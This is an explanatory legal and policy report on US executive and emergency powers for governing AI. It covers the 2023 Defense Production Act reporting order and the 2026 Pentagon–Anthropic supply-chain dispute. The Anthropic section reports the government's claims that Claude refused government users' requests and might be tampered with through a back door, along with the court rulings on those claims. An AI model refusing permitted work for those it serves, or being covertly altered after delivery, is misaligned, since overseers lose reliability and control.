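# Executive and Emergency Powers as Fast Instruments for Governing AI

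## Executive and emergency powers, and the argument for using them on AI

Executive powers are legal powers that a president, a minister or a government department can use without first asking the legislature for a new law. Emergency powers are executive powers that become available only after a government declares an emergency. In the United States, most of these powers come from statutes that Congress passed to address problems other than AI. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president prioritise contracts, finance production and survey industry for national defence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president regulate foreign economic transactions after declaring a national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military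 uses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adds detail to laws and updates them through measures called delegated and implementing acts.

Governments have already used some of these powers on AI companies. President Biden used the DPA in a 2023 order to make AI developers report to the government. In June 2026 President Trump's Commerce Department sent an export control directive to Anthropic, which then took two of its models offline, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

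### Five legal instruments and where each gets its force

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the US, passing one takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The Constitution gives statutes their force, and a statute can create duties for anyone. Many statutes let the executive settle the details within stated limits, a power called delegated authority.

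Agency rules fill in the details that a statute leaves open. They bind companies much as a statute does, but only within the limits of the delegation. In the ordinary procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on a policy proposal by OpenAI, defends this procedure, arguing that open consultation guards against capture by the regulated firms and that predictable rules let those firms plan. The procedure is also slow. Khan's example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report four years after Congress passed it.

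An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. No statute gives the president a general power to issue such orders, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), an introduction for the Congressional Research Service. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power granted by the Constitution or a statute. On domestic matters, that power usually comes from a statute. In April 2020, for example, President Trump instructed the Secretary of Agriculture to keep meat and poultry plants running through the COVID-19 pandemic. The instruction bound the Secretary because it came from the president, but any legal power over the processors had to come from the Defense Production Act (DPA).

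Orders are quick because the president can skip steps that an agency cannot. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind notice and comment, does not let courts directly review the president's own actions. A 1962 order by President Kennedy sends draft orders through the White House budget office and the Attorney General, but a president who ignores it faces no legal consequence, and Richards notes that some significant orders have bypassed it. Agencies do not share the president's exemption, so a company can still sue over an agency's action to carry out an order, and a court can set that action aside if it conflicts with a statute.

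An order to a single company is narrower and can be quicker still. An agency writes to one recipient, using a power it already holds under a statute. In export control, the standard form is the is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. The department takes no public comment first and need not tell anyone else the terms. But such an order lacks generality. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal essay wary of hurried responses to new technology, counts among the law's neglected virtues that it applies to all persons, "politically favored or not".

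Declaring a national emergency only makes available special powers that Congress has already written into many statutes. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, has compiled a guide to these powers. The president or Congress can declare the emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must do so formally and name the statutory powers to be activated, and Congress has a way to countermand the declaration, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains. IEEPA also requires an unusual and extraordinary threat with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act (NEA)* (2025). This requirement is hard to apply to AI because American companies build many of the strongest models.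 A president relying on IEEPA would have to identify a foreign source of the threat, such as foreign users or thieves. The DPA's contract powers and ECRA require no emergency declaration.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The idea predates the current AI boom. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who says the problem has always existed, and Larry Downes, who argued in a 2009 book that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google offers some recent evidence. The department sued in 2020, and the judge ruled in 2024 and decided on remedies in 2025. By then chatbots had changed how people look for information, so, as The Daily Economy's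 *Regulating Yesterday's Market* puts it, the remedy will take effect in a different market from the one in which the case was argued. Acting earlier does not easily solve the problem, because of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is young, nobody can foresee its effects well enough to write good rules, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to manage.

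### The argument in six premises

The case for governing AI through executive power answers the pacing problem with instruments that already exist. It needs six premises.

1. AI capability, and some danger with it, grows faster than legislatures act.
2. Some of the harms cannot wait for a statute.
3. The executive can bind companies sooner than a legislature can.
4. Existing statutes already give the executive the power to do so.
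5. The executive can undo its mistakes cheaply.
6. The public keeps enough control over what the executive does.

Someone who accepts all six premises has a strong reason to want the executive to act now. But two of the most prominent voices in the American debate firmly hold some of the premises and reject the conclusion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts premises 1 and 2. He wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in a datacentre. His remedy, though, is a new statute that would require outside testing of the most capable models and let the government block their release. President Trump asserts premise 4. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he posted in September 2026, according to Roll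 Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But he had also called the alarm over AI a "hoax", which contradicts most of premise 2.

### Does AI outrun legislatures?

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revisits the original estimate that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew a little more than threefold a year. A forum post on the update, *METR Time Horizons*, put the newer pace at tenfold a year, doubling in under four months, though its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. The figures are least certain for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

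Hacking is the field where an AI model's capability comes closest to being the danger itself, and that capability has jumped sharply between models. The testing company Irregular had two OpenAI models try to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra on 63%. On the hard challenges, the success rates were 17% and 39%, and neither model solved a challenge in the top class. At the start of December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built to test attacks, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

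Over the same months, Congress passed no law on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Committees cleared eleven AI bills during the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House was then due to leave for a recess lasting until early November, even as some Democrats asked the Speaker to keep it in session until it had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). In late November there was still no consensus bill. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, attributed this to committees competing over which should lead.

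That record reflects both slowness and refusal to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, Roll Call reported. Premise 1 covers only legislatures that are still catching up with a problem, not those that have looked at it and declined to act. The difference also matters in the constitutional test of presidential power, which depends partly on what Congress has said. Not all legislatures are equally slow. Amodei points to transparency laws for AI developers in California, New York and Illinois. Premise 1 holds up well for Congress but is too strong as a claim about legislatures in general.

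The main objection to premise 1 is that even if AI capabilities grow quickly, their effects do not keep pace. A capable model changes little until people adopt it, and adoption takes time. In an example from Amodei's own essay, a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline in the US or Europe, and inventing drugs faster does not by itself shorten that wait. Downes's formula also supports the objection, since it lists social and economic systems, along with the law, as things that change slowly. If hospitals and factories need a decade to reorganise around AI, a legislature could take three years to pass a law and still act in time.

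This objection is much weaker for cyberattacks. An attacker needs access to a model and a vulnerable target, and does not have to wait for a regulator's approval or for an industry to retrain its staff, so a released capability can do harm within days. On 1 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier models change the risk calculation for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the centre's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching flaws within hours.

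### Which harms cannot wait?

The strongest evidence for premise 2 concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and allow anyone with enough computing power to run it. A government can order a company to restrict access to weights it has kept private, but no order can recall the copies once the weights are public. In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's 2025 evaluations. On those figures, a government has about half a year to act on a dangerous capability while a few companies still control it, whereas the 2022 incident-reporting act has gone about four years without a settled definition.

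There are two reasons for caution about that half-year. First, AISI warned that its result cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the real interval could be longer. Second, success on a test network does not mean a model could cause a disaster. After Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks, AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network, but said the simulations were easier targets than real environments. Outside hacking, premise 2 rests more on forecasts, such as Amodei's belief that biological risks may soon follow.

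Some critics object to acting quickly at all. An article in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, describes lawmakers under the pacing problem as choosing between premature regulation and further study, and considers premature regulation more damaging. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, borrows from finance to argue that a regulator who waits holds an option to act later with better information. It adds that more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents already bear on AI. The argument for waiting is good where harm builds slowly and the government can still intervene afterwards, but poor for model weights that are about to become public, because the option expires on the day of release.

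### What premises 3 to 6 depend on

Premises 3 to 6 concern the instruments, and the sections that follow test them against what governments have done. All four are open to dispute. On premise 3, an order can be signed quickly but impose its first binding duty much later. On premise 4, the Civitas Institute argued in May 2026 that the president has no legal basis for a regime of vetting models before release, because Congress did not write the DPA for that purpose. Trump later posted the contrary view.

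The legal basis for Premise 5 is that a president can generally revoke any earlier executive order, including a predecessor's. Revocation may not repair the damage an order has done to a company or its customers, and a new president can just as easily revoke an order that was working.

Premise 6 has the most historical evidence against it. According to the Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*, Congress never meant to remove every obstacle to using emergency powers when it delegated them, but its checks have not always worked as planned. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces how presidents first used the DPA to speed up supplies of steel and rubber for the Korean War and later used it to ease a baby formula shortage, though it accepts that a few situations may require swift executive action. A 2026 Lawfare article charges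 that the Trump administration used the national energy emergency he declared to get around environmental statutes instead of asking Congress to change them.

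## Making AI companies report: the Defense Production Act and the 2023 order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on the AI models they were training. Biden based this requirement on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which made the order a practical test of premise 4, that existing statutes already give the executive enough power.

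### The survey power in section 705

Section 705, codified in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and require any person to file reports, keep records, open premises to inspection or testify under oath. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for administering or enforcing the DPA. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

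The section also limits the power. Before using it, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government cannot publish its answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The power expires two years after the rest of the Act.

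In practice the power belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls. Under procedures set out in its regulations, BIS surveys companies to study an industry and recommend policy. It usually asks about employment, supply chains, production and research. Most of these surveys have been one-off efforts that led to a long assessment, as Bullock explained in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank. BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

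### What section 4.2 required

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties on two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). Until the government's standards institute issued guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include any tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to build or obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual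 events, or replicate itself.

The second group, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, had to report the cluster's location and computing power.

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and set default thresholds until it did. A year later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that changed some of those thresholds.

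| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | more than 10²⁶ operations in training | the same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10²³ operations in training | left to a separate survey |
| Clusters: theoretical top speed for AI training | 10²⁰ operations per second | more than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Clusters: networking | over 100 Gbit/s, in a single data centre | over 300 Gbit/s, with no single-site condition |

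An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A cluster running at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters do not reach their theoretical top speed, and at 40% of it the company would cross the threshold after about 29 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster at full speed would reach it in under 17 minutes.

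The thresholds measure computation, which is only a proxy for danger. A company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations, which is one reason the order required Commerce to keep updating the thresholds. In September 2024, BIS believed that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the reporting requirement was aimed mainly at future models.

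Another part of section 4.2 dealt with foreigners who rent American computing power to train AI. Because those customers were foreign, Biden could rely on IEEPA there, under a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015.

### One survey, and a rule that stalled

BIS sent its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. Three days later, Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024) that the administration was also looking at legislation in Congress.

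A single survey could not satisfy an order that called for information "on an ongoing basis". On 11 September 2024 BIS therefore proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, and gave the public a month to comment. The procedure had these steps:

1. Every quarter, a company emails BIS if it has carried out, or plans within six months to carry out, a training run or a cluster purchase above the thresholds.
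2. BIS sends the company questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this each quarter, and can stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

The questions had to cover the subjects in the order, including weight security and red-team results, but BIS wrote that they "may not be limited to" those subjects. It could also ask about anything else relevant to the safety of the models or to national security. The reporting duty would have applied to very few companies. BIS put the number above the thresholds at between zero and 15, and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

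The leading AI developers did not object to reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from the AI policy institute IAPS, proposed a voluntary channel through which individual employees and third parties could report too. That would have addressed an obvious weakness of the scheme, which relied on companies to report on themselves.

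BIS never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but that did not by itself withdraw the proposed rule. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still placed it at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). A later law-firm summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not mention the rule, even among the withdrawn ones, though it covers only rules affecting international trade. The rule's formal status is therefore unclear, but as a proposal it has no legal force.

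Federal policy has since moved towards voluntary arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Trump's 2026 order on frontier models as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring a licence or prior clearance. But in October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

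### Civilian AI and the meaning of "national defense"

The reporting duty was lawful only if the DPA's definition of "national defense" covers AI models built for civilian customers. The definition includes programmes for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and a few other purposes, and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

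Mehra (2025) makes the fullest argument against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Mehra reads the definition as a closed list of tangible needs. Presidents have used the Act to relieve shortages of things such as weapons, minerals, ventilators or vaccines. AI was not in short supply, having brought in more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Biden's order. Mehra also argues that the order's concerns about bias, fraud and lost jobs have little to do with defence. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected more broadly in its comment on the proposed rule that the DPA is an emergency statute, and that the government should not use it outside emergencies for purposes unrelated to defence production.

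Bullock replies that Congress has repeatedly widened the definition, and that presidents of both parties have long used the Act for purposes with no direct link to defence production. During the energy crisis of 2000–2001, for example, the government used it to direct natural gas to California. BIS made a more specific link to defence, arguing that manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment, and that the government therefore needed to know which companies could supply the most capable models.

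The defenders have the better case on this point. The emergency objection is weak because the Act's own policy, which Mehra quotes, is to meet defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Mehra's complaint about bias and jobs applies to other parts of the order. Section 4.2 mentions national defence and critical infrastructure, and the tests it names concern risks such as biological weapons and software flaws. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure covers "cyber-based" systems, so a model that can break into them is at least arguably within the Act's scope. Mehra could call such threats speculative in January 2025, but the hacking results of 2026 make that harder to argue.

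### From one-off surveys to standing reports

Even if the DPA covers AI, the power to survey an industry may not include the power to monitor it permanently. Bullock argues that nothing in the DPA's text prevents a survey from being continuous. Section 705 supports his reading because it lets the president act "by regulation" and require people to file reports and keep records, which suggests more than a single questionnaire.

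Historical practice suggests otherwise. Most earlier surveys under section 705 were snapshots with an end date, and in 2003 Congress referred to "industry studies". Unease about the power is also old. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992, he objected that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses.

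A company challenging the rule would have had a stronger argument under the section's own limits. Officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they use the power. BIS said its purpose was an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry" to inform policy, and it could ask about more than the listed subjects. Bullock, who supports the rule, acknowledges that both the questions and the purposes for which BIS uses the answers might change over time. A company could argue that an inquiry whose purpose can change has no defined purpose. BIS could reply that it had named the subjects in advance and that every inquiry needs follow-up questions. Both readings are plausible, and BIS could have avoided much of the legal risk by limiting each survey to a fixed period and restating its purpose before starting another.

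The requirement that adequate data not already exist elsewhere poses a smaller problem. AI companies were voluntarily giving the government some safety information, so one of them might have argued that a compulsory survey was unnecessary. But the government could fairly call that information inadequate, because the companies chose what to share.

### Safety tests

The order's most novel demand was for safety test results. Mehra describes section 4.2 as requiring both testing and reporting, but its text required only reporting. A company had to describe any red-teaming it had done, and if it had done none, it would have had no results to report. This makes the demand easier to defend, because section 705 plainly authorizes the government to obtain information, whereas ordering a company to run new tests would need some other authority.

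The dispute is over whether the information serves the administration of the DPA, as it must. Mehra argues that the order's demands looked more like preparation for regulating AI than help in supplying the armed forces. Mehra cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order by President Clinton under another broadly worded statute. The court required a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the statute's purposes, so a general benefit to the country would not be enough.

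BIS tried to show such a connection. If a model behaves unpredictably inside a weapon, soldiers may die, so the government needs to know how developers have tested it. If an enemy can disable or manipulate a model, the military cannot rely on it. If terrorists or hostile states could use a model to develop weapons, the defence industry has to prepare. These are real defence reasons, though the first two apply most clearly to models the military might buy.

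Supporters of the rule sometimes said things that supported Mehra's argument. Bullock welcomes it as "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models". The Bureau of Industry and Security, announcing the proposal, spoke of guarding against abuses that could undermine "global security and stability", a much wider aim than keeping the armed forces supplied. A judge could have quoted both as evidence that the defence argument was a pretext. These remarks do not make the rule unlawful, since information can serve two purposes, but they leave safety testing as the part of the scheme with the weakest link to the DPA.

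Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, which could defeat the reporting requirement even if the words of section 705 cover it. Under this doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless it did so clearly. Mehra thinks the cost of compliance and possible delays to new products might make the requirement significant enough, and cites the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 as a sign of political weight. This seems doubtful given BIS's figures, because requiring at most 15 rich companies to send emails and answer questions is a small burden next to the rules that courts have usually struck down on this ground. The argument would be much stronger against an order that used the DPA to block a model's release.

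The two sides partly agree. Mehra accepts that a president could lawfully use the DPA to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, as long as the order addressed specific foreign threats and tangible defence needs, and Bullock accepts that Congress would ideally authorise a reporting system explicitly. They disagree about how closely each question must relate to defence supply, and no court has decided that for section 4.2. Only a company required to report was likely to have standing to sue, and Bullock saw no sign in October 2024 that any of them wanted to. He quotes James Baker, a former federal judge, who in 2021 called section 705 "clearly written" but still expected its use on AI companies to cause controversy.

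### What a report can and cannot do

Section 4.2 and the proposed rule allowed the government only to collect information through required reports. BIS could not have delayed a training run, demanded a safeguard or stopped a release. A company could have reported that its model gave real help with biological weapons, released the model the next day, and still been in compliance.

The information could also have come too late. Suppose a company decides on 20 April to start a twelve-day training run in May. Its next quarterly notice is due on 15 July, and it then has 30 days to answer BIS's questions. It could release the model in June and first describe its safety tests to the government in August. Companies usually plan large runs well ahead, so the six-month planning window would have caught most of them earlier, but it would have missed a run decided on quickly. Reporting twice a year,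 as Anthropic requested, would have lengthened the delay.

The reporting requirement offered modest benefits. Every company above the reporting threshold would have faced the same legal duty, including any that had made no voluntary promises. Officials would have learned which companies were planning the largest training runs and how well they guarded their model weights, and would have practiced interpreting safety tests before they needed to act on one. The public would have learned much less, because section 705 of the Act keeps such answers confidential.

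The rule might have had a larger effect through other powers. In *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, Egan, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden judged the rule's requirements limited, but warned clients that BIS could use the information to design export controls on AI models. BIS would have run both the reporting survey and the controls, and unlike a survey, an export control can forbid a company to send its model abroad.

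## Making a company serve the government: priority orders and the 2026 Pentagon dispute

Title I of the DPA lets the president make a company work for the government, which goes much further than the survey power behind President Biden's reporting rule. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which had refused to lift two limits on what the military could do with its Claude models.

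### Priority orders and allocation

The government most often uses Title I to have its orders filled first. A federal agency puts a priority rating on a contract or purchase order, and the company must fill that order before any unrated or lower-rated one. The Act protects the company from damages claims if this delays a commercial customer's delivery. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025), a law-firm briefing, cites a government count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. A rated order might require an AI company to process the military's requests before those of other customers.

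Title I also contains two stronger powers. The president can require a company to accept a contract it does not want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate for the national defence. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, but the former judge James Baker has documented that presidents have barely used it since. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls both powers largely untested.

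The president can issue a Title I order only if he or she considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace also requires two findings: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. An ordinary rated order can go ahead without these findings. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents them as a condition of using Title I at all, which is broader than the statute's wording.

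### The ultimatum of February 2026

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed, sets out this history as undisputed.

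In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a separate reason for each limit. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law did not anticipate. If so, a promise to obey the law would protect people poorly. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

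Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. In the Pentagon's view, the president and his appointees, not a software company, decide how to use the armed forces within the law. Under Secretary Emil Michael also had a practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

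On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier, or invoke the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### The same model on new terms, or a different model

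Whether Hegseth could lawfully have carried out the DPA threat depends on what he would have ordered. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says the Pentagon could have demanded that Anthropic either supply the existing model without the contractual limits or retrain Claude to remove its built-in safety behaviour.

Both sides have a serious argument about the existing model. The government can argue that it wants the same product, with the same weights, and that the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses extends to the terms of sale. Anthropic can reply that it does not offer Claude without the limits to anyone. Commerce Department regulations give Anthropic some support, since they normally let a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, but the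 department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. The facts in the lawsuit also favour the government, because the limits on military use were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so dropping them would have left the model unchanged.

The case for forced retraining is weaker. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Title I does not clearly let the government order a company to make something it does not already make. Two federal agencies have concluded that it does. Baker objects that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The government's one good textual argument is that the Act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item. But the major questions doctrine would count against such a broad reading,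 and the First Amendment might too if training a model is a form of expression, which courts have not settled.

Rozenshtein's closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused because Congress had chosen not to give the courts that authority. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on a statute that only fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the DPA expressly grants a power to compel.

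The distinction would have mattered because Anthropic also trains its models to decline some tasks, and new contract terms do not undo that training. If the Pentagon had wanted a model that never refused a lawful request, it might have needed the order with the weaker legal basis. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, which would have undercut any claim that the military could not meet its needs elsewhere. No court has ruled on these points, because Hegseth never issued a DPA order.

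### From indispensable supplier to supply chain risk

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth followed with the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which are military contractors and supply its computing power.

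Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, knew of only one earlier public use of such powers, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. They also thought the government had contradicted itself by treating Claude as both indispensable and too dangerous to keep within one week. The government's best answer is that a supplier that can restrict how the military uses its product during an operation is a reliability risk, whatever its intentions. That is a good reason to change suppliers, which the Pentagon could have done by letting the contract end.

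The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic therefore sued in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Company's right to respond | none in the statute | notice and a chance to respond, which the agency head can delay in urgent cases |
| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
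| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by penalising the company without first giving it a hearing. Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, and that the section did not authorise a ban on contractors' private dealings with the company. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum. Its main claim was that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door after delivery, and the government had since backed away from that claim. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

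The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

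The different results partly reflect the wording of the statutes. One refers to "an adversary", which hardly describes a supplier in a contract dispute, while the other refers to "any person", which plainly includes one. The judges also interpreted the same events differently. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticism, while Katsas found that it was reacting as a customer to a refusal. The evidence that Claude turned down government tasks is weaker than it sounds. The government's briefs in San Francisco repeatedly cited an incident involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The Pentagon's doubt about future operations is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic intended to keep its two limits.

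The appeals ruling matters to other companies because it lets the government treat a supplier's openly stated conditions as a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for adding to contractors' uncertainty. Officials who can exclude a company on these grounds have less need to use the DPA to pressure it.

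Both disputes could continue. The appeals panel delayed the effect of its decision, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which that court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor. The day after the San Francisco judgment, Whitford (2026) noted in *US judge’s forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* that appeals were possible.

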